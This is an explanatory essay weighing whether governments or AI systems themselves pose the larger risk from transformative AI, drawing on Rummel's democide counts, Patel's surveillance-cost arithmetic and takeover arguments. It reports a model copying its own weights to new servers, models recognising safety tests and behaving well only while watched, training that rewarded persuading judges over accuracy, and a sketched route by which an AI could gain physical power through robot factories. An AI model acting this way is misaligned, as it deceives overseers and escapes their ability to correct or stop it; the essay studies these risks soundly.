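# Whether states or the technology itself pose the larger risk from transformative AI

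## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming, recognising faces or planning. Many researchers and officials expect it to change society profoundly, but they disagree about where the main danger lies. Some fear governments, which could use AI to watch their citizens, suppress opposition and fight wars. Others fear the AI systems themselves, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that very capable systems will do what people want, or stop when told to. Still others think that neither danger can be understood without the other.

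This disagreement affects which policies people support. People who mainly fear the technology will often want governments to regulate it, slow it down or even take it over. People who mainly fear governments will want to keep powerful AI out of their hands, so they may see that remedy as the very thing to avoid.

### Transformative AI, states and coercion

Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy used the term to decide which AI projects to fund. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) lists three ways a system could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that changes society on that scale. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs, or more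 than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could drive the change itself, as an advanced surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might.

This is a loose test. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that it is far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. The looseness matters here because two people can use the same word and picture different machines. Someone who imagines a camera network that recognises every face in a country and follows orders perfectly is almost bound to see the state as the problem, while someone who imagines software that runs laboratories and designs its own successors is as likely to see the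 technology as the problem.

The German sociologist Max Weber defined a state in 1919 as the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. France, for example, is a state. Its police may arrest a shoplifter, while a shop's guard may do only what French law allows. A government is the people and offices that run a state. An AI developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable AI models, and it may be richer than many states without being one. *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, a libertarian essay in Mises Wire, starts from Weber's definition. Its main complaint is that AI scientists speak of what "we" should do about AI, as though state and society were one thing.

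State coercion is a state's use or threat of force, punishment or economic ruin to make people or firms comply. A ministry coerces a chipmaker when it tells the firm to hand over its designs or lose its export licence, but not when it offers a good price for them. The term applies whether or not the coercion is justified, so a court order that shuts a dangerous laboratory is also coercion.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

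Misuse is harm that people do with AI as their tool, whether they are criminals, company managers or officials. A hacker who gets an AI system to help him attack a power grid is misusing it. The harm comes from the hacker's intention, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in such cases the system may work exactly as its designers planned.

Some definitions of misuse are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts as misuse only harm that a user intends "against the intent of the developer". Under this definition, a secret police force that trained its own model to pick out dissidents would not be misusing it, and neither would an army whose supplier approved of the use. The definition suits a company deciding whom to keep away from its models, but it leaves out too much for a comparison between states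 and the technology, so the wider sense is more useful here.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach a location, but while the coin stayed there, nobody could have distinguished this from learning to collect the coin by watching the agent. An aim can also go wrong because the people who set it chose a poor stand-in for what they wanted. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right but did not make its answers more accurate. Neither case hurt anyone, but the worry is that the same faults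 could do harm in a system that runs something important.

Alignment always means alignment with somebody's intentions, so an AI system that did exactly what a dictator wanted would be aligned with the dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods could in principle reduce the first risk without increasing the second, but that many current methods plausibly make misuse worse.

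Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, a system might copy itself to servers in several countries and keep working against its operators after they switch off the original. Researchers have seen part of this in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that the experimenters had presented as its own. They write that full loss of control requires three things: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. The tendency could come from misalignment or from a person who instructs a system to break free. Deployment is a human decision that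 officials or managers will often make.

Experts do not agree on how bad a situation has to be before it counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether people could regain control. They propose three grades: "deviation" for events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people could still contain with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction.

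People can also lose control of AI that doesn't resist them, if they come to rely on it for so many decisions that they can no longer take those decisions back. Safety work is an early example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to check whether that oversight works.

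### Four senses of "larger risk"

A "larger" risk can mean one that is more probable, one that is more severe, one whose damage is harder to reverse, or one that effort would do more to reduce. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about states and AI.

Risk is usually defined as a combination of probability and severity. Suppose danger A has a 20% chance of killing a million people, and danger B has a 1% chance of killing a billion. A is twenty times as probable, but its expected death toll is 200,000, compared with 10 million for B. A is the greater concern if the question is what is likely to happen, and B is if the question is where the most lives are at stake. Published probability estimates for AI catastrophes help answer only the first question, unless they come with some account of the damage.

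Ratings of actual AI scenarios show the same reversal. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, scored catastrophes that arise from human decisions about AI, once for plausibility and once for severity:

| Kind of catastrophe | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Decay (society grows fragile through failing infrastructure, unrest or the spread of weapons) | High | Moderate to low |
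| War | Moderate | High |
| Stable totalitarianism that spreads across the world | Low | Moderate to high |

Decay ranks first in one column of the table and last in the other, which shows that a ranking can reverse when only the question changes. Martin judged war the biggest threat overall. But he says the scores rest on initial intuition, and he left out takeovers by misaligned AI, so the table cannot settle whether states or the technology pose the larger risk.

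Reversibility is the second of two axes on which Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios. They call it persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. Reversibility matters just as much for political dangers. A brutal government that falls after thirty years leaves its successors free to rebuild. Lock-in, a political order so stable that later generations cannot change it, could be worse than such a government even if it killed fewer people.

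Risks also differ in how much effort can reduce them. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to do much to prevent AI mistakes, where a system does harm without any sign that it "knew" better. They think developers can do far less about what they call structural risks, the harms that arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, because these often need new norms or institutions. So a modest danger that effort can reduce may deserve attention before a greater one that it can't. The answer will also depend on who is asking, since engineers can do little about parliaments and legislators can do little about training methods.

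### Why the blame does not simply divide

Many possible catastrophes can't be attributed to the state alone or the technology alone. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of AI that unsettles nuclear deterrence, which is neither plain misuse nor a plain accident. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, which leaves it unclear whether the system or the person is at fault.

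An example with invented numbers makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a country has a reckless state and AI that is hard to control, and that together these give it a 30% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how fixing one or both faults changes that chance.

| Constructed example | AI hard to control | AI easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless state | 30% | 6% |
| Careful state | 10% | 1% |

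Fixing the state alone lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and fixing the technology alone lowers it by 24. These reductions add up to 44 points, which is more than the original risk of 30, while fixing both lowers the risk by 29. On the simplest reading, the 15-point difference between 44 and 29 represents catastrophes that require both faults. For example, a government might rush a half-tested system into its nuclear command and cause a disaster. Either fix alone would prevent this, because a careful government would have waited and a controllable system would have done no harm, so adding the two reductions counts the disaster twice.

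Epidemiologists know this problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites a global study that attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8% because some of the people who died both smoked and drank, and avoiding either habit would have prevented their disease, so their deaths count towards both shares. In the invented country, the same method would attribute 67% of the danger to the state and 80% to the technology.

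Which factor looks larger then depends on what one holds constant. If AI is hard to control, a better state lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. Better technology lowers it by only 9 points, from 10% to 1%, if the state is already careful. Comparing those two figures suggests that the state matters more than twice as much, while the opposite assumptions put the technology ahead by 24 to 5. All four figures are correct, but each comparison measures the two factors against different baselines. With a shared baseline, these particular numbers put the technology ahead by four points, either 24 against 20 or 9 against 5.

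Even that small lead assumes the two repairs are equally feasible. If the same budget would pay for all of the political repair but only half of the technical one, and half the repair brought half the benefit, the 24 points would shrink to 12 and the state would come first. This is why a question about blame and a question about what to do can have different answers. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* notes that some researchers use percentages of this kind only to separate the causes of a disease that they understand from those they do not, without considering any intervention. But a government or charity choosing where to put its money needs to know what changing one factor would achieve while the others stay the same.

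### The positions in the debate

People who see the state as the greater danger point to its record, which Mises Wire considers the worst of any "bad actor", and expect AI to strengthen an institution that already has police, prisons and armies. Those who put the technology first answer that a system nobody can correct would be dangerous in anyone's hands, including those of a well-meaning government. A third position concerns the incentives of states: rulers have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could end that need. In one of Martin's scenarios, mass unemployment leads members of the elite to question the political rights of people who no longer contribute to the economy. A fourth position is that the danger comes from whatever small group controls the best systems, in a government or a company. That group might use them for an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate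 seizure of power that relies on AI instead of human supporters. People who hold these positions disagree on several questions. Does AI make repression work, and does it make repression last? Do states' rivalry and secrecy lead developers to build AI less safely? How far can a government force a developer to do what it wants? Would regulation, treaties or public ownership reduce the danger, or mainly give more power to the people some of them fear most? How do the risks compare in size in each of the four senses?

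## The case that the state is the greater danger

People who see the state as the greater danger worry that AI will do what officials tell it to do. They can hold this view without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

### The actor that the warnings leave out

AI scientists often warn that their technology could fall into the hands of "bad actors". Mises Wire complains that they never mean the state by this, and attributes the omission to their training, which rarely includes politics. It also objects to calling the government "we". This objection comes from Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian economist, who argued in *Anatomy of the State* (1974) that the rise of democracy had strengthened the habit. People who speak this way will regard government control of AI as control by everyone.

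To show that the state is already involved in AI, the essay notes that two American agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, funded early research on neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems. It adds that the software company Palantir supplies US agencies with tools for analysing data about the population, and that Anthropic and Meta have offered the government their models. These facts show that the state can easily obtain AI, but not that it controls the companies, because an old research grant gives an agency no say over what a firm later does with the results.

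Even so, the essay leaves open whether AI will favour the state or the public. It argues that television strengthened rulers and that social media now strengthens the public. AI could help citizens too, by explaining bills in plain language, going through public accounts and checking officials' claims. The essay suggests that much could depend on whether AI is open, decentralised and encrypted. So the libertarian argument gives a reason to watch the state closely, but it doesn't establish that AI will make the state stronger than the people it rules.

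### "1984" and "The Terminator"

David Sacks went further when he was the White House's "AI and crypto czar", its chief adviser on both technologies. He was speaking in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast episode that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted on 3 November 2025. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he said of the biggest risk from AI, "it's not the Terminator. It's 1984". *The Terminator* is James Cameron's film about machines that make war on people, and *1984* is George Orwell's novel about a government that watches its citizens and rewrites the past.

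Sacks feared that governments would use AI for censorship and surveillance. People increasingly get their information through AI, so a government that can influence the models' output can influence what the public knows. He expected laws against "algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado, Illinois and California to have this effect, because developers would distort true answers to avoid liability. He also thought that personal AI assistants would come to hold complete information about their users, which would make the assistants a perfect tool for government surveillance.

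One of Sacks's examples is weaker than he made it sound. Google's Gemini model once produced pictures of a Black George Washington, which Sacks treated as a result of President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order promoted diversity policies, but a company can adopt such policies without government pressure.

Sacks also gave reasons for discounting the Terminator scenario. He said that AI systems do not set their own objectives and that people have to prompt them and check their output. He saw five companies overtaking one another with none pulling away, and took this as evidence against the prediction that one system would keep improving itself until it left the rest behind. He also suspected that the automated AI researchers some people expect to bring about general intelligence would already need to have it.

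These reasons are not enough to support Sacks's conclusion. In the coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people set the agent's objective, but it still learned a different one. Competition between five companies makes it less likely that one will dominate, but all five could end up with systems they cannot control. Sacks was also describing AI as it stood in November 2025, and he doubted that anyone could predict it more than five or ten years ahead.

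After he left the White House, Sacks repeated on a Politico podcast that the biggest danger was a government that used AI to watch, control and censor people. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*, he also warned that an AI system that has learned to lie for political reasons could lie about what it is doing. If he is right, a government could cause the kind of deception that people who mainly fear the technology worry about.

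### Patel's argument from leverage

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more general reason to expect AI to favour the state in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026). He wrote it during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so his immediate target was the same administration that Sacks had served. Patel argues that AI gives everyone more leverage on whatever assets and authority they already have, and that governments gain the most because they already have a monopoly on violence.

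This argument is incomplete. Suppose a government has 100 units of power and its opponents have 10. If AI triples both, the government has 300 and its opponents have 30. The difference between them has grown, but the government is still ten times as powerful as its opponents. AI shifts the balance toward the government only if it increases the government's power by a larger factor than its opponents'.

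Patel's remarks about obedience give a reason why it might. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the army, the government and private business within twenty years. Until now rulers have had to rely on people, who sometimes refuse. In 1989 East German border guards did not shoot at the crowds crossing the Berlin Wall. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a nuclear early-warning station, decided that a report of five American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. An army of AI systems that follow every order would free a government from this limit. The government's opponents would gain much less from obedient AI, since protest movements consist mostly of volunteers who already agree with their aims.

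Patel points out that such an army would be a success for alignment in the narrow sense, since it would do exactly what its commander intended. He would therefore like AI systems to have a robust moral sense, which might lead them to refuse orders. But he concedes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and a system that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse a decent government that wants to correct it. People who mainly fear the technology therefore have reason to resist this protection against the state, because it makes AI harder to control.

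Patel does not think companies can solve the problem by refusing to help. He expects many others to be able to train equally good models within twelve months of any advance, so a government could then use an open model, which anyone can download and run, or find a more willing supplier. He concludes that only laws and norms against AI-enabled surveillance and censorship can preserve a free society, although he distrusts broad regulation of AI for the same reasons he distrusts the state.

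### What it would cost to watch every camera

Patel's main example is surveillance. He argues that American law already allows much of it, because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not protect data that people share with banks, phone companies or email providers. This overstates the law somewhat, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to get extended records of a phone's location. But Patel's larger point is that agencies have never had enough staff to go through the data they can obtain, and that AI could do this work.

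Patel estimates what it would cost the government to monitor surveillance video with AI. He writes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a good open model can process a million tokens (the small units into which a model breaks text or images) for 10 cents. He assumes that the government processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame. Each camera then yields 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, which amount to 3.15 billion tokens and cost $315 to process. The total for all 100 million cameras is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

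Patel then assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. This is the right price to track, because analyzing a camera's footage will take no more ability in 2030 than it does today, while the newest models may stay expensive. But he gives no source for the rate, and his 2030 forecast depends heavily on it. The table applies three rates to the same $31.5 billion, starting in 2026.

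| Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2027 | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (Patel's assumption) | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| Threefold | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $389 million |
| Twofold | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

By 2030 the highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest. Patel's claim that watching the whole country might then cost less than remodelling the White House depends on prices falling fast. His broader claim that processing the video will become affordable doesn't depend on this, because the US government could pay $2 billion a year if it wanted to.

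Processing is only part of the cost. Many of the cameras belong to shops, landlords and homeowners, and the government would have to buy or compel access to each one and connect it. If a frame takes up 100 kilobytes, the network would have to carry a terabyte of images every second. Patel counts the tokens that go into the model but not the tokens in its descriptions of the images. He also leaves out the work of recognising that a man on one camera appeared on another an hour earlier. Some of these costs may fall, but there is no reason to expect all of them to fall tenfold a year.

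False alarms would add to the cost. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a model that raised a false alarm once in a million frames would raise 864,000 a day. Checking them would take a great many officers, but a government willing to arrest innocent people could skip most of that work, so this cost would restrain the most dangerous governments least.

One frame every ten seconds could also miss a person who walks past a camera between frames. One frame a second would cost $315 billion at Patel's starting price.

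Patel's estimate may also be too high because repression does not require a government to watch everyone. It could monitor only the 1% of cameras nearest to newspaper offices, opposition headquarters and places of worship. On his assumptions, processing their images would cost $315 million a year at the 2026 price. For targeted surveillance, the price of AI may therefore matter less than whether the law lets the government connect the cameras. Only evidence from real surveillance programmes can show whether such surveillance would make repression more effective.

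Patel has a historical reason for doubting that the law would hold. The 2001 Patriot Act let the US government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that provision to collect the records of every phone call in America, on the theory that some might turn out to be useful. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The case shows that officials in a democracy can secretly interpret a legal limit very loosely, but also that one employee could still expose them.

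### Rummel's count of killing by governments

The best-known numbers for the claim that the state has the worst record of any bad actor come from the American political scientist R. J. Rummel. He coined the word "democide" for murder by governments. It covers the intentional killing of unarmed people by officials carrying out government policy, and it includes deaths from deliberate famine and from reckless treatment in labour camps, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle.

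In *20th Century Democide* (1994), Rummel estimated that governments killed almost 170 million people in this way between 1900 and 1987, and thought the true figure could conceivably be near 360 million. By comparison, he put battle deaths in all the international and civil wars of the period at about 38.5 million. He worked from more than 8,100 estimates he had collected from over a thousand sources.

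Many of these victims were foreigners, though people often describe them as citizens killed by their own governments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Data on Mass Murder by Government in the 20th Century* (2022), which relies mainly on Rummel's work, places 6.9 million of the Soviet Union's killings in areas it had conquered. Most of Japan's 6 million victims were civilians in countries it occupied. The difference matters for AI because a state's domestic camera network threatens its own citizens, while its autonomous weapons may mainly threaten its neighbours.

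Rummel thought that unchecked power made such killing possible. He argued that in a free society, people belong to many overlapping groups with different interests, journalists investigate what officials are planning, and unhappy insiders leak it, so a government can hardly unite behind a plan to murder its citizens. He attributed only about 1% of the killing to democracies, and nearly all of those victims were foreigners killed in wartime, as in the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities. He added that democracies carried out even these killings under secrecy and censorship.

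If democracies account for 1% of the killing, the figures are evidence against unchecked governments far more than against states in general, which weakens the more sweeping libertarian argument. But the figures also strengthen Patel's argument, because several of Rummel's checks depend on people inside the government who might object or talk to a journalist. If AI systems replaced these people and always obeyed, a country could keep its democratic constitution but lose some of the protection that Rummel credited to democracy.

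### How far the count can be trusted

Rummel's total depends heavily on what he counts as murder. He later raised his total for the whole century, 1900–1999, by half, from 174 million to 262 million. A web page also called *20th Century Democide* explains that he added 38 million for the famine in China from 1958 to 1962, which he had previously left out, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule.

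In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) examined Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia. He found that Rummel had relied largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased writers, and that his estimates were much too high compared with population research. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, which Dulić considered especially doubtful where the estimates lie far apart. If the true number of deaths is 100,000, for example, no estimate can be too low by more than 100,000, but a careless one can be too high by a million.

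Rummel disputed the criticism, and Dulić answered in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that Rummel had avoided its central point, the quality of his sources. Yugoslavia hardly affects the total, since The Volokh Conspiracy's tables give it 1.1 million deaths out of 213 million. The criticism would matter much more if Rummel had used similar sources for China and the Soviet Union, which make up most of the total. Dulić raised that possibility, but his study did not test it.

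Harff (2017), in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, agrees that Rummel nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses. But Harff, a political scientist who has compiled her own data on genocide, also defends him on the grounds that nobody can count such deaths reliably, because few killers keep records. She lowered her own estimate of deaths in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge from between 1.9 and 3 million to about 1.2 or 1.3 million after reading a demographic study by the CIA.

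The state's record is terrible even allowing for these doubts. If Rummel's first total were twice the true figure, governments would still have murdered 85 million people, more than double the number he counted as killed in battle. The doubts are a bigger problem for precise calculations, such as ranking one regime against another or projecting a death rate into the future.

Harff's objection to Rummel's explanation is more serious. Rummel wrote that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely", but Harff points out that some very authoritarian states, such as Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, have executed only hundreds of people. Democratic Sri Lanka authorised squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989–90 while fighting a rebellion. She concludes that power makes mass killing possible but is not its root cause. The largest death tolls came from regimes trying to remake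 society according to an ideology.

Rummel's *Statistics of Democide* reports that the link between totalitarian power and killing holds across religions, regions, levels of development and country sizes, and that rebellions and wars also help to predict killing. Harff objects that Rummel never tested his thesis with a measure that treats democracy as a matter of degree. Her own research partly supports him. She found that, when other risk factors were present, state failure was three and a half times more likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder under an autocracy than under a democracy.

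### Whether states also save lives

Defenders of the state reply that Rummel counted the people governments killed but not the people they protected. Police and courts deter murder, and a strong government can stop armed groups from fighting each other. Rummel rejected the textbook view that governments exist to protect people from an "anarchic jungle", and thought it absurd as a description of regimes like Pol Pot's or Idi Amin's. But examples of the worst governments don't show that ordinary ones fail to protect anyone.

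Rummel's first total comes to about 1.9 million deaths a year, at a time when the world's population averaged roughly 2.7 billion. By this rough calculation, governments would have had to prevent about 70 violent deaths a year for every 100,000 people to save as many people as they killed. Anthropologists disagree about how violent societies without states have been, so nobody can say with confidence whether governments prevented that many.

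Some of the killing in Rummel's count also happened because no state was in control. He treated rebels and warlords who held territory as governments, so his figures include the Chinese warlords of 1917–49 and the communist forces that fought for China before 1949. The Volokh Conspiracy's tables attribute about 4.4 million victims to these two groups. Neither was a state by Weber's definition, since neither had a monopoly of force. Harff cites research finding that mass killing often follows a sudden change of rulers or happens in civil wars where a government faces a major armed challenge. So weakening a state could increase the danger if it led to a civil war.

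Still, the reply does not answer Patel's argument. Countries already have governments and police, so the question with AI is usually what happens when those governments also get cheap surveillance and soldiers who never refuse orders, rather than whether to have a state at all. A government might need only modest powers to prevent most murders, and further powers might mainly help it act against its critics. If so, the state could have saved more lives than it took in the past and still become more dangerous with AI.

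### From past killing to a new technology

Rummel's count is good evidence about governments' motives. Governments with very different cultures and technologies have murdered people on a vast scale, by shooting them, starving them and working them to death. Future governments may well want to do the same, and use AI to do it.

The record of past killings by governments is weak evidence about how often they will happen again. Of the 219 regimes or groups Rummel studied, fifteen were responsible for 151 million deaths, almost nine-tenths of his first count. An average over all governments is therefore a poor guide to the next century, because so much depends on whether a few extreme regimes appear and what they can do. The fifteen regimes also relied on large numbers of human guards, informers and soldiers. If AI can replace these people, a future regime may be able to do more harm than past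 ones did.

The historical record is least useful for comparing the danger from states with the danger from the technology. At the start of July 1945, nuclear weapons had killed nobody in war, while governments had killed tens of millions of people by other means. Anyone who ranked future dangers by past deaths would have put nuclear weapons last. Uncontrollable AI similarly has no record because it does not yet exist, and if it did cause human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

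Death tolls may also be the wrong measure of the danger. A government that can predict and stop every protest may have less need to kill its opponents than Stalin or Mao did. AI could then reduce the number of people governments murder while making the worst governments much harder to remove.

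## The case that the technology is the greater danger

Patel fears an army of AI systems that obey every order. People who see the technology as the greater danger doubt that anyone knows how to build such an army, because developers cannot yet choose the goals of a very capable system. A government that tried might lose control of its machines, as anyone else might.

### From training to takeover

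The argument begins with how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it. Different aims can produce the same good score, as with the agent that learned to go to a place instead of a coin. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend the most pessimistic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy, but people with that taste later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

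David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, doubts that tests would reveal a wrong aim in time. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that researchers have worked on three problems for over a decade without solving them: how to give a system a chosen motivation, how to test whether it is safe, and how to understand the way it reaches decisions. He left the institute partly because he thought safety tests gave false assurance. A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and Krueger said that Anthropic had been "pretty sure" its latest models recognised when it was testing them.

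An unintended aim would often be harmful. Suppose a system's real aim is to raise a number on a company's sales dashboard. It could raise the number further with more money, more computers and access to the dashboard's database, but it could not raise it at all once the company had switched it off or retrained it. The same would be true if the number counted solved equations or planted trees, so systems with very different aims would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid correction. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It applies much less to a system whose only aim is to finish today's translation, which would gain little by seizing a data centre. But developers want to sell agents that work on long projects without supervision, and the argument is about those systems.

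A system that seeks power could fail to get it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described to Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 how software in a data centre might gain physical power. Its owners would convert car factories to make robots, which need parts similar to those in cars. Until there were enough robots, the system could tell unskilled workers through their phones where each part goes. The robots would then build more factories. For most of this process the system would not have to fight anyone, because people would build the machines for profit or to keep up with a rival.

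Kokotajlo argues that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass does. Grass is evidence that physics allows such growth, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone could design machines that achieve it. The speed of growth matters because people would have far more chances to notice and correct a takeover that needed thirty years of factory building than a faster one.

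Mattila, who is sceptical of doomsday scenarios, complained that nobody had shown him how one would happen. Krueger conceded that "we do not actually know". Defenders of the argument often reply that anyone can predict a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. That is a fair reply only to someone who already accepts that AI will be much more capable than people in the relevant ways.

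Better government would not change any of these steps. An honest parliament cannot tell which aim a training run has produced, and a system would have the same reasons to gather resources under a democratic owner as under a dictator. But a government can affect whether anyone builds the system. Krueger wants governments to get rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the means of making them. Although he fears the technology, he thinks the source of many of the problems is "more likely to be social than technical", because competition could lead people to build ruthless systems deliberately.

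### How confident the pessimists are

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Krueger is less certain. He considers human extinction "more likely than not" on the present course but also sees a good chance that things will turn out well. Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and extinction by default, and puts the chance of a good future with international agreements and a democratic say over the values of AI at roughly 25–30%. The other 70–75% includes outcomes in which people survive but miss that future, so it is not his estimate of extinction.

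Some of this disagreement could come from small differences over how likely each step is. Suppose a superintelligence will exist, and catastrophe then requires that it has the wrong aims, that those aims lead it to seek power, and that it succeeds. Someone who gives each step a 95% chance, assuming the ones before it, should put the chance of catastrophe at 86%. At 80% each, the chance falls to 51%, and a sceptic who gives each step even odds should still put it at 12.5%. These numbers are invented, and no experiment can yet supply real ones, but they illustrate how someone can think every step likely and still be far from certain of catastrophe.

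### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more general reason to think that technology could destroy civilisation without a wicked government. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

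Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate the glass, but the method would get out, and among billions of people some would use it.

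Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially where their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

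He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do enormous damage | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
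| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead because they misjudge it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Misaligned AI could fit more than one of Bostrom's types. If developers and governments all wrongly believed a system was safe, the result would be a Type 0 disaster, which even perfect cooperation between states would not prevent. If they knew the risk but went ahead because they feared a rival would go first, it would be Type 2a. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the first atomic bomb. Its makers correctly calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. He suggests that if they had found a 1% chance that it would, they might have tested it anyway for fear of a German bomb.

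### Why Bostrom turns to a stronger state

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He dismisses the first, stopping technological development altogether, as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The second is to change people's motives, which would do little against weapons that anyone can make. If one murderous person is enough to destroy the world, reducing the number of such people from a thousand to five hundred hardly helps. He estimates that a reduction by half might cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

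That leaves policing that can stop a crime before it happens, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Bostrom's example of what such policing might involve is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI interprets the recordings, and officers look into whatever the AI finds suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Patel's 2026 estimate for America is about $93 per person for processing the video alone. The two describe similar systems, but Patel is worried about how a government would use one, whereas Bostrom fears that people may one day need one to survive.

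Policing within each country would not stop a state from launching a nuclear attack. And if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore argues that some vulnerabilities need both domestic policing and stronger global governance. He also doubts that the world could wait for a clear warning, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days. One option would be to build the system in advance and hold most of its powers in reserve, though Bostrom admits that this could make oppression more likely.

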